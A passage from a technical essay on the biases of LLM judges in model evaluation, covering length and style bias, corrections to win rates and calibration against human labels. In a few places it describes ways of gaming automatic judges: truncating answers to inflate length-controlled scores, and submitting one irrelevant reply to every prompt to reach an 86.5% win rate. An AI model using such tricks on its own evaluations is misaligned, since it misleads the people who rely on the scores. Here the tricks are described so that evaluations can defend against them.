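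Comparing every model at the baseline's length also helps models that write less than the baseline. On AlpacaEval, the baseline is GPT-4 Turbo, whose answers average 2,049 characters. The June version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140, and the correction raised its score from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. A Mistral model tuned with DPO, which averaged 2,616 characters and gave the best of 16 sampled answers, dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%, about level with GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues suspect that such open models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. That seems likely, but GPT-4's 30.2% is still a predicted score for longer answers that it didn't write.

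Developers can also abuse the correction by keeping a model's best answers of about the baseline's length and cutting all the others to a few characters. The short answers lose and the full ones win, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%.

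They guard against this manipulation by penalizing large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, so the regression attributes poor results to the model term first and uses length only for what remains. The penalty lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate, and barely changed the scores of ordinary models. A tuned model that often stops too early by accident could also get an inflated score, so a length-controlled win rate far above the raw one is a reason to read some of the model's shortest answers.

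A simpler correction averages a model's win rate on prompts where its answer is longer than the baseline's with its win rate on prompts where its answer is shorter. If a model wins 60% of 450 longer cases and 40% of 50 shorter ones, its raw win rate is 58% and its balanced win rate is 50%. But half of the balanced win rate comes from just 50 prompts, which raises the standard error from 2.2 to 3.7 points. This method was also the easiest to manipulate, with the truncation trick raising the balanced win rate by 40.8 points.

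Correcting for length alone does not remove the effect of formatting or tone. Dubois and colleagues point out that researchers can add other features to the regression that corrects for length.

### Matching reference answers by length

Hu and colleagues avoid the regression by changing the baseline's answers. In their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 Turbo wrote five reference answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares a 350-word answer, for example, with the reference from the 200-to-400 band.

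They base this on a theory that splits an answer's quality into two parts. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer, which depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by its conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. They assume that quality is proportional to the sum of the two. It's hard to see why a probability should be added to an entropy, but the split is useful for interpreting their experiments.

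Three copies of GPT-4 Turbo's original answer, submitted as a single answer, won less than half the time against the original. Asking the model for more detail raised its win rate, and asking for brevity lowered it. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, therefore rewarded the extra information that usually comes with length, including information a user might not need, rather than length alone.

Hu and colleagues also collected human preferences for answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote under three instructions. The third instruction asked for a detailed, relevant and logical response. All figures are win rates in percent.

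| Instruction | People, original baseline | Length-controlled judge | People, matched references | Judge, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The length-controlled rate predicts people's preferences between answers of equal length, so the matched human results in the third column are a better standard for it than those in the first column, where people saw answers of different lengths. The conclusion that the rate is badly out of line with human preference is unfair because it relies on the first column. The largest error is 24 points against the first column and 9.5 against the third.

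The remaining error occurs with the third instruction, where people preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to references of similar length, but their length-controlled score is no higher than that of the original answers. The correction probably discounted some real quality. This evidence is weaker because the references were written to a word target, which can make an answer worse by adding filler or cutting useful content. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

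They then used both benchmarks to test how much of DPO's gain comes from length. Tülu 2 is a family of open models released with and without DPO. These are the win rates in percent before and after DPO:

| Model | AlpacaEval | AdapAlpaca | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B | 3.6 → 8.3 | 5.8 → 9.0 | 204 → 283 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 4.4 → 10.8 | 8.1 → 13.2 | 193 → 277 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 7.3 → 15.7 | 10.9 → 17.9 | 184 → 267 |

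DPO made the answers about 40% longer. It improved the win rate at every model size, even on AdapAlpaca, where the reference answers are matched in length. In percentage points, the gain there was 68% of the gain on AlpacaEval at 7B and 84% at 70B. Because the win rates are so low, percentage points understate the effect of length. In log-odds, the scale used in the regression above, the gain on AdapAlpaca was between 53% and 67% of the gain on AlpacaEval.

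Even these figures may overstate DPO's benefit, because the length bands are wide. At 7B, the mean answer length is 204 words before DPO and 283 after. Both fall in the 200-to-400 band, so the judge would compare answers of these lengths with the same reference, and the longer answer could still benefit from its length.

### Whether newer judges still favor length

Judges from 2026 seem to penalize padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested this with 500 pairs of correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. They padded one answer in each pair and told the judges to ignore length. Padding the worse answer lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 86% to 72%, and padding the better one raised it to 95%.

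All five 2026 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, showed the opposite tendency. When the better answer had padding, their median accuracy fell from 97% to 85%. Lukassen and colleagues count this as a bias, but some of these "errors" may be good judgments, because the better answer was better for being clearer, and padding makes an answer less clear.

Padding is an artificial test, and models from the same generation can react to it differently. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long but supposedly no better. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With only 50 pairs, the last two scores are compatible with no preference. All five judges usually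 preferred a complete answer to one that had been cut off, so those that did not favor padding could still detect missing content.

Ordinary answers give a more realistic picture of how much judges favor length. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges, most of them from 2024 or 2025, with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time on average, compared with 60.2% for people. Ten of the 12 judges favored longer answers more than people did.

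The excess depended on how much the answers differed in length. For overall quality, it was −0.2 points when the lengths were within 25% of each other and +9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Mikhailov and colleagues warn that longer answers also differ in content, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. But it suggests that length bias matters little when comparing two tuning methods that produce answers of about equal length.

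The most optimistic but least convincing result comes from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found correlations of less than 0.011 between the length difference and the verdict. Even a perfect judge should show some correlation if better answers tend to be longer. With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically move such a correlation by about 0.02, so 21 values this close to zero suggest that something in the calculation canceled out. Norman and colleagues caution that their result covers only one prompt and one measure.

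The direction of length bias, like that of position bias, depends on the judge. If the length coefficient in the worked example were −0.3 instead of 0.6, the raw win rate would be 39.4%, and the correction would raise it to 45.0%.

### What to report

Researchers should report both the raw and length-controlled win rates, as well as the mean answer length for each model and the baseline. If the two rates rank the methods differently, the conclusion depends on whether users want the extra text. Researchers should say so instead of choosing one rate after seeing the results.

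It should also show the win rate in bands of length difference. Here is an invented direct comparison of methods A and B on 500 prompts:

| Length of A's answer compared with B's | Prompts | A's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20% shorter | 50 | 44 |
| Within 20% | 150 | 50 |
| More than 20% longer, but less than double | 200 | 58 |
| At least double | 100 | 70 |
| All | 500 | 56.6 |

A's overall lead comes entirely from prompts where it wrote more. At similar lengths, the methods are tied, although with 150 prompts the 95% interval for A's win rate runs from 42% to 58%. A may still be better, because the prompts in the last band may be ones that needed a long answer. Reading 20 or 30 of those pairs would help show whether the extra length was needed.

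Fixed bands can end up nearly empty. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) avoids this by sorting examples by length and splitting them into four groups of equal size. The same approach works for length differences, but if A almost always writes more than B, there may be no group with answers of similar length, and the experiment then gives little evidence about how the methods compare at equal length. The paper's four judges were less accurate on longer outputs in three of six datasets, so verdicts on very long answers may deserve less trust.

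When correct labels are available, it is easy to check the judge itself for length bias. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes the judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. A judge that scores 85% on the first kind of pair and 70% on the second has a length bias of 15 points, unless the second kind is harder.

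The experimenter can also test the starting checkpoint with an added sentence asking for detailed answers, as in the AlpacaEval experiment. If that sentence raises the checkpoint's win rate as much as tuning did, the judge's score gives little reason to prefer the tuned model. If the tuned model still beats the prompted checkpoint when their answers are about the same length, length probably doesn't explain its gain.

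## Separating substance from style

Style means the features of an answer that can change while its claims stay the same, such as headings, lists, bold type, tone and how confident the wording sounds. Confidence is a borderline case, because replacing "probably" with "certainly" changes the claim. Judges can reward style as well as length.

### What a rude tone costs

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled test. The researchers took a DPO-tuned Llama 3 8B model's Arena-Hard answers and created several versions of the full set, each changed in one respect. They introduced factual errors themselves and used GPT-4o-mini to make the other changes. GPT-4o-mini then judged each version against the usual baseline.

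| Change to every answer | Loss of score (%) |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8 |
| One important fact changed | 13 |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63 |
| Rude and sarcastic tone | 96 |

The losses are relative to the original score, so a model that started at 40% would drop to 34.8% with the factual errors and to 1.6% with the sarcasm.

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges are lenient about errors and harsh about unusual style, but the comparison is uneven because the changes differ so much in size. In their published example, a long answer explains how to build a chatbot that reads data files. The version with a factual error reverses one line of advice near the end, while the sarcastic version mocks the user in nearly every line. The judge may have missed the error. The judge's prompt also called for a friendly tone, so the judge was following instructions when it marked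 down the sarcasm.

The 63% loss isn't purely about style either, because the rewriting prompt for the compressed version asked for the removal of "helpful tips and commentary", which a user may want. Repetitive vocabulary lowered the score less than the factual error did, even though it directly violates the judge's instruction to reward varied wording. The experiment is good evidence that a hostile tone can ruin a score and that one wrong statement often doesn't, but it is weak evidence that style in general outweighs substance.

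### Five criteria or one impression

In another experiment, Feuer and colleagues told the judge to compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. They calculated each model's score on every criterion and correlated it with the model's overall score. These are the averages for four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet):

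| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The same judge produced all six scores in one response, so its overall assessment of each answer may have influenced the scores it gave on individual criteria, which psychologists call a halo effect. The result therefore doesn't prove that style decides the verdict.

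The judge probably did not apply the definition of good style in its instructions, which called for varied and creative writing without long lists, generic introductions or pat summaries. The sample answer from the top-scoring model opens by praising the user's idea, consists mostly of headings and lists, and ends with a summary and a wish of good luck. Yet the ranking by style was identical to the overall ranking, so this model must have come first on style too.

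Feuer and colleagues also ran a factor analysis on 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments, looking for hidden variables that make several scores rise and fall together. Correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81. Correctness was also moderately linked to a second factor, so the judge sometimes separated it from the rest.

Averaging inflates such correlations as well. Suppose the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each single rating, whether for style or overall, adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. On single answers the two ratings correlate at only

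$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+1^2} = 0.20.$$

Averaging over 500 prompts reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.002 and raises the correlation to 0.99. The correlation between model averages can therefore be nearly perfect even when style is only weakly linked to the verdict on any one prompt.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found that the five criterion scores together explained about 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's individual verdicts, but only about 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it judged without reasoning. After the verdicts were converted into Arena-Hard ratings, the criteria explained nearly all of the variation. Feuer and colleagues say the rating formula hides the uncertainty, but averaging over hundreds of prompts could have much the same effect.

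Most of the criteria in that study correlated with each other above 0.93. Asking the judge for one criterion at a time changed the scores a lot but not the ranking of the models, so the overlap isn't just a result of asking for all of them at once. Separate "correctness" and "style" scores from one judge may therefore be, in effect, the same measurement.

### Higher judge scores without better test scores

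Feuer and colleagues' 2024 paper also compares judged benchmarks with tests that have known answers. Across eight leading models, LiveBench and HELM, two collections of such tests, correlated with each other at 0.94. Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM.

With eight models, these correlations are very rough. The 95% interval for the 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. Chatbot Arena, where people vote, also correlated at only 0.65 and 0.68 with the two collections, so a difference between what people like in a chat and what the tests measure may explain much of the gap. The paper's statement that judge preferences don't correlate with concrete measures is too strong.

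The preference-tuning experiment by Feuer and colleagues is more useful here. It applied five methods to the same fine-tuned Llama 3 8B checkpoint and tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard and on groups of tests with known answers. All scores are in percent, and the world knowledge group includes mathematics and coding.

| Method | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
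| No preference tuning | 4.4 | 23.2 | 41.4 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 22.1 | 42.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 23.6 | 42.9 |
| R-DPO | 13.6 | 21.7 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 |
| IPO | 15.7 | 21.3 | 38.6 |

IPO did best on Arena-Hard and worst on both of the other measures. The five methods have the same order on world knowledge and instruction following, and it is almost the reverse of their order on Arena-Hard, with a rank correlation of −0.9. Some of this must be chance, since the margins of error are about 0.5 points for world knowledge and 3.5 for instruction following. (The paper also gives the untuned model's Arena-Hard score as 9.2 in another place, though every method beats that too.)

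The table doesn't prove that style produced the Arena-Hard gains, because a tuned model might write better explanations and letters, which none of these tests measure. But it would be wrong to conclude from the Arena-Hard column that IPO made the model more knowledgeable.

### Markdown against plain prose

Soumik's April 2026 study isolates formatting much better. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content twice, once as plain prose and once in markdown, a markup for headings, lists and bold type. Five judges compared the two versions in both orders. The style bias is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so a judge with no preference scores 0.

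Soumik also tested several remedies. One made the judge reason step by step before giving its verdict. Another combined that reasoning with five criteria to score and showed the judge each pair in both orders, recording a tie if the verdicts conflicted. The last three columns give each judge's percentage agreement with human labels on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench.

| Judge | Style bias, basic prompt | Agreement, basic prompt | Agreement, reasoning | Agreement, combined remedy |
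|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |

Having the judge reason step by step was the best remedy for style bias, but most of the bias remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias fell from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49. This method needs only one call, although the judge writes more text.

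The combined remedy gave Claude its largest gain in agreement with people, 11.5 points, but Claude's style bias rose slightly to 0.73. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias hardly changed, at 0.74, and Llama's fell to 0.35. So a judge can agree with people more often and still favor markdown as much as before. The remedy takes two calls, and Soumik estimates that it cost about 0.1 cents per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.5 cents with Claude, or $0.50 and $7.50 for 500 prompts.

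The combined remedy can also make a judge less accurate. It cut Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5% on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has superficial appeal. One answer in each pair is clearly better, so every tie that comes from conflicting verdicts is an error. Reasoning alone raised Claude's accuracy on the same test from 74% to 87%.

Soumik also recommends converting all answers to one format before judging or telling the judge to ignore formatting, but neither remedy was among the nine strategies in the study. The instruction may have little effect, because judges often fail to follow such requests.

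### Tone and citations in newer judges

All five of Soumik's judges date from 2025 or earlier. Lukassen and colleagues also gave the 2026 judges from their padding test 150 similar pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten one answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone without changing the conclusion. The results on these pairs were not encouraging.

The newer judges showed almost no position bias. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 of their verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older judges. However, the newer judges reacted to emotional tone at least as strongly as the older judges did.

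As with padding, the changed verdicts may not all be due to bias, because an angry rewrite can make the clearer answer less clear. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, which could mean that some changed more than the tone. Lukassen and colleagues say that only human judgments of the same pairs could settle this.

In the same experiments, adding an invented citation to the better answer made judges less favorable to it. Feuer and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that adding genuine references to a model's answers cut its Arena-Hard score by almost half. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, often called the references unnecessary. This criticism was reasonable, because they matched the general topic but often had little to do with the answer.

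### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Human voters respond to style as well. In 2024 OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena, and Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* points to GPT-4o-mini's frequent use of lists and line breaks, and to Claude's refusal of too many requests. A refusal is a difference in substance, so a correction for style should not remove its effect.

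The group that ran the site introduced such a correction in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), and the ranking changed. The method works like length control, with formatting added to the Bradley-Terry regression behind the ratings:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\Big(\theta_i - \theta_j + \sum_k \beta_k d_k\Big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the strength of model $i$, and $d_k$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $k$, such as length or the number of headings, list items or bold phrases. The coefficient $\beta_k$ measures how much voters in general reward that feature. The ratings come from the $\theta$ values alone.

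Suppose model P beats model Q in 55% of votes, which is a lead of 35 rating points. Suppose also that P's answers always have one standard deviation more formatting than Q's, and that the regression coefficient for formatting is 0.3. The log-odds of a win for P are 0.20, and subtracting the formatting effect leaves a difference in strength of 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. With equal formatting, the regression predicts that P would win only 47.5% of votes, which is a deficit of 17 points.

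A regression can't estimate the formatting coefficient from votes between P and Q alone, because P's answers always have more formatting, so the effect of formatting can't be separated from other differences between the two models. The estimate has to come from votes on other models, and it is valid for P only if formatting affects votes about as much in P's answers as in theirs. The correction is the same whether a model uses a table where one helps or puts headings in a poem.

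A later extension, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (also posted as Arena's *sentiment control*), also controls for the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. The developers acknowledge that the analysis is observational and that positive answers may also be better. As with length control, the regression can therefore remove some real quality along with the style.

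These corrections also depend on the judge responding to an actual answer. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted the same irrelevant reply to every prompt and reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2. In an ordinary comparison of two tuning methods, searching for repeated text and carefully reading some winning answers would catch anything so crude, but Zheng and colleagues warn that a determined cheat could make such replies harder to spot. They call for benchmarks to develop defenses against cheating.

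### When style is part of quality

Correcting for style makes sense only if style isn't part of what the user wants. A recipe is easier to follow as numbered steps, and a patient with a frightening diagnosis has good reason to care about tone. LMSYS likewise notes that both style and substance matter to human preference.

Lists and headings probably help more in a technical answer than in a story, and Soumik's results by topic suggest that judges partly account for this difference. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred markdown in every mathematics and factual comparison but had no overall preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o leaned toward prose.

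Most judges still seem to favour markdown more than people do. Two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Llama's figure understates its preference, because it called about a quarter of the pairs ties and almost never chose prose. Two people are too few to establish what readers want, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. But if people's preference for markdown is that slight, a judge that picks it nearly every time gives it far more weight than they do.

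Whether to count style depends on the claim and on where the answers will be used. If a paper claims that users will prefer the answers of a model tuned with SimPO, style belongs in the score, provided the judge gives it about as much weight as those users do. If the paper claims that SimPO makes answers more accurate or more complete, a gain from formatting doesn't support the claim. Markdown that displays properly in a chat window turns into stray symbols in a plain-text email, and a voice assistant can't show a bold heading.

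A developer may also be able to get lists by adding a sentence to the prompt, so the comparison should include the starting checkpoint with that instruction, as in the test for length.

### The reformatting test

For two tuning methods, an experimenter can change the formatting directly instead of estimating its effect with a regression. The test works on saved answers:

1. Choose one common format, such as plain paragraphs in a neutral tone, with no headings, lists, bold type or emojis.
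2. Have a model that is unrelated to the judge rewrite every answer from both methods into that format. It should see one answer at a time, without the method's name, and keep every claim, number, caveat and mistake.
3. Have the same model reword the original answers again, this time keeping each answer's own format and tone.
4. Check a random sample of the rewrites against the originals for lost, added or corrected claims.
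5. Judge all three versions with the same judge and prompt, in both orders.

The third step is a control, needed because a rewriting model may also improve clumsy sentences or fix errors. These changes make the two methods' answers more alike even if their formatting stays the same. Without the control, the experimenter would attribute the whole drop in the lead to formatting.

Here is an invented result for methods A and B on 500 prompts:

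| Version of the answers | A's wins | A's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 60 |
| Reworded in their own style | 290 | 58 |
| Rewritten as plain prose | 270 | 54 |

Rewording alone cuts A's lead over an even split from 10 points to 8, and using the same format for both methods then cuts it to 4. The best estimate is that half of the 8-point lead came from style.

That estimate is quite uncertain. Suppose that, between the reworded and plain versions, A lost 70 of its wins and gained 50 new ones. The drop of 4 points then has a standard error of

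$$\frac{\sqrt{70+50-20^2/500}}{500} = 2.2 \text{ points},$$

so its 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 8.3 points. The interval for A's win rate in plain prose runs from 49.6% to 58.4%. Five hundred prompts are enough to show that A won the original comparison, but not to show how much of the lead was style or whether any of it was substance. With 2,000 prompts, both intervals would be half as wide.

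Rewriting can change more than the experimenter intended. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, compressing the answers removed useful content along with the padding. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) reports that asking a model for one style also changes other features of its writing. The experimenter should compare the lengths of the answers before and after, because switching to prose may shorten A's answers more than B's, which would bring length back into the comparison. For formatting alone, a short program that deletes the markdown symbols is safer than a model because it leaves every word in place, but it can't change the tone and may leave lists that read awkwardly.

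If A's lead disappears when the answers are rewritten in plain prose, the experimenter can check whether readers prefer the formatting by showing the judge and a few people 100 of A's original answers, each paired with its plain version. If the judge picks the formatted version 90% of the time and people pick it 57% of the time, most of the lead came from the judge's bias toward formatting. If people also pick it 90% of the time, A has learned a way of writing that they like, and the win is real even though the content of A's answers is no better than B's.

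## Checking the judge against people and correcting its errors

A judge may favor one method's answers for their length, their formatting or their resemblance to the judge's own writing. An experimenter who looks for such biases one at a time can miss some. Comparing the judge's verdicts with people's on a sample of prompts, called a calibration set, measures the combined effect of all these biases. The experimenter can then correct the win rate, though the corrected figure is often much less certain than the original.

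Collecting more verdicts from the same judge doesn't remove a bias. Han and Kim tested this on 23 pairs of models where Chatbot Arena voters preferred one model at least 60% of the time. With 25 verdicts per pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 reliably picked the voters' favorite on 22 pairs. Even with up to 100 verdicts, Claude Opus 5.5 failed to do so on 8 pairs and GPT-6 Luna on 16. Adding judges has limits too. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight judges matched human labels less often than one small model tuned on human preferences.

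### Building a calibration set

The experimenter should draw the prompts at random from the comparison and show people the same two answers that the judge receives, in random order and without the methods' names. Choosing prompts where the judge's verdict seemed uncertain would bias the estimate of its errors on the rest.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 labelled items per condition and treats 15 as the absolute minimum. For win rates, 30 is still very few, because the standard error from 30 human verdicts alone is about 9 points, compared with 3.5 points from 200.

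Arawjo also warns against adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at these labels. The judge would then agree with people more often on the labelled prompts than on the unlabelled ones, and the correction would be too small. Changes to the judge's prompt need a separate set of labels.

The labellers should be people whose opinion matters for the claim. *DSArena* (2026) had users and three judges compare reports written by data-analysis agents. On 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. The judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these pairs, while users chose it in 41%. This doesn't prove that the users were wrong, because the judges decided which report was more correct. Calibrating to those users would still move the score towards what users like, so a claim about accuracy needs labels from experts who check the content.

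### When people disagree

To estimate a win rate, it is usually better to label many prompts once than a few prompts several times. Suppose 80% of readers prefer A's answer on half the prompts and 20% prefer it on the other half. With 300 labels, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points if each label is on a different prompt, and 3.8 points if 100 prompts get three labels each.

Taking a majority vote also changes what the score measures. If 60% of readers prefer A on each prompt, A's win rate among individual readers is 60%, but it wins 64.8% of majority votes among three readers. With a very large panel, A would win nearly every majority vote. To measure how often a reader prefers A, an experimenter should average the individual votes and count a tie as half a win.

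Some repeated labels are still worth collecting, because they show how much people disagree. Three labels on each of the first 50 prompts and one on each of the rest would be a reasonable plan. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Judging the Judges*, did something similar with answers to trivia questions. Their three annotators matched the majority 98.5% of the time, so they used one annotator for the rest, but people rarely agree that closely on chat preferences.

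Disagreement between people also makes it harder to measure how good a judge is. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found that judges agreed with the human majority more than pairs of people agreed with each other. That comparison favors the judge, because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's opinion.

A fairer test is to hold out one human rater and compare both that person and the judge with the pooled opinion of the others. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) did this for three sets of software-engineering ratings. The best judge from each original study did worse overall than the held-out people. Judges sometimes seemed to beat people on the most disputed items, but for code summaries, a human rater put in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage. This happens because an item counts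 as disputed only if the other raters disagree, which makes those raters look bad.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of prompts on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. Two raters who flip coins agree half the time, so Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two raters chose A and B at the same rates as they do now, but independently of each other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

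Neither number shows which way the errors run. In this invented example, people prefer A on 100 prompts and B on 100:

| | Even-handed judge | Tilted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A where people prefer A | 90 | 100 |
| Picks B where people prefer A | 10 | 0 |
| Picks A where people prefer B | 10 | 20 |
| Picks B where people prefer B | 90 | 80 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
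| A's win rate according to the judge | 50% | 60% |

The tilted judge has exactly the same agreement and kappa as the even-handed one, but it turns a tie into a clear win for A. A calibration report should therefore give all four counts. In the drug-discovery study, Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the human majority about completeness on 7 of 30 questions, and it was stricter on all seven.

The share of disagreements does limit the damage. With 90% agreement, a win rate on the same prompts can be off by at most 10 points. (Thakur and colleagues write that judges with over 90% agreement can give scores more than 10 points from people's. That is impossible for right-or-wrong marks on a single set of answers, so their agreement figures may be averages over several models.)

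Kappa also depends on how evenly wins are split between the two models, and it can be low despite high raw agreement when one model wins most prompts (*From Feelings to Metrics*, 2026). If people preferred A on 180 of the 200 prompts, a judge that still agreed with them on 90% of the prompts A won and 90% of those B won would have a kappa of only 0.59.

A judge with a low kappa can still correctly identify the better model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite matched voters on 22 of Han and Kim's 23 pairs with a kappa of only 0.30. Averaging over many prompts largely cancels random errors, but not a consistent bias toward one model.

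### How often judges agree with people now

People usually defend model judges by citing the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites that study as finding over 80% agreement between strong judges and people. According to *MindTailor* (2026), people in the study agreed with each other about 81% of the time when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included.

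Newer judges agree with people on MT-Bench about as often as earlier judges did, and agreement is lower on some other data. The table also includes results from *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training caregiver agents.

| Source | Human verdicts | Raw agreement (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues, 21 judges | Experts on MT-Bench | 79–85 | 0.38–0.51 |
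| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, one judge | Majority votes on 400 pairs | 81 | 0.64 |
| *DSArena*, three judges | Single votes on 500 pairs | 66–67 | – |
| Han and Kim, five judges | Single votes on 4,000 pairs | – | 0.05–0.30 |

Norman and colleagues attribute the whole gap between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench to chance, which can't be right. For their best judge, 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 would require 69% agreement by chance. With two possible verdicts, that would happen only if the same verdict made up about 81% of both the judge's and the experts' choices, but Norman and colleagues describe the labels as balanced. They left human ties out of the agreement figure and seem to have included them in kappa, so the two numbers were probably computed on different sets of prompts.

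Comparing judges with single votes also makes them look worse than they are. If a judge matches the majority of readers 90% of the time and an individual voter matches it 75% of the time, the judge and the voter will agree on only about 70% of prompts. Han and Kim's kappas are lower still because they removed tied votes but let the judges declare ties, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. They also cite an analysis by Arena in which, when twelve judges were unanimous, voters agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. This low figure could come from noisy votes, a taste that the judges share, or both.

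### Correcting a win rate with two agreement rates

The simplest correction needs two numbers from the calibration set. Among prompts where people prefer A, let $q_A$ be the share on which the judge also picks A, and define $q_B$ the same way for B. If people prefer A on a share $\theta$ of all prompts, the judge's win rate for A is the share of prompts on which people and the judge both pick A, plus the share on which people prefer B but the judge picks A.

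$$p = q_A\,\theta + (1-q_B)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_B - 1}{q_A + q_B - 1}.$$

Suppose the judge agrees with people 85% of the time when they prefer A and 70% of the time when they prefer B, and it gives A a win rate of 56%. The corrected win rate is

$$\frac{0.56 + 0.70 - 1}{0.85 + 0.70 - 1} = \frac{0.26}{0.55} = 47.3\%,$$

so the estimated winner changes from A to B.

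Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct disease rates for errors in screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, first released in November 2025, apply it to model judges and give an interval that includes the uncertainty in the two rates. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the squared standard error is

$$\frac{1}{(q_A+q_B-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\theta^2 q_A(1-q_A)}{m_A} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_B(1-q_B)}{m_B}\right].$$

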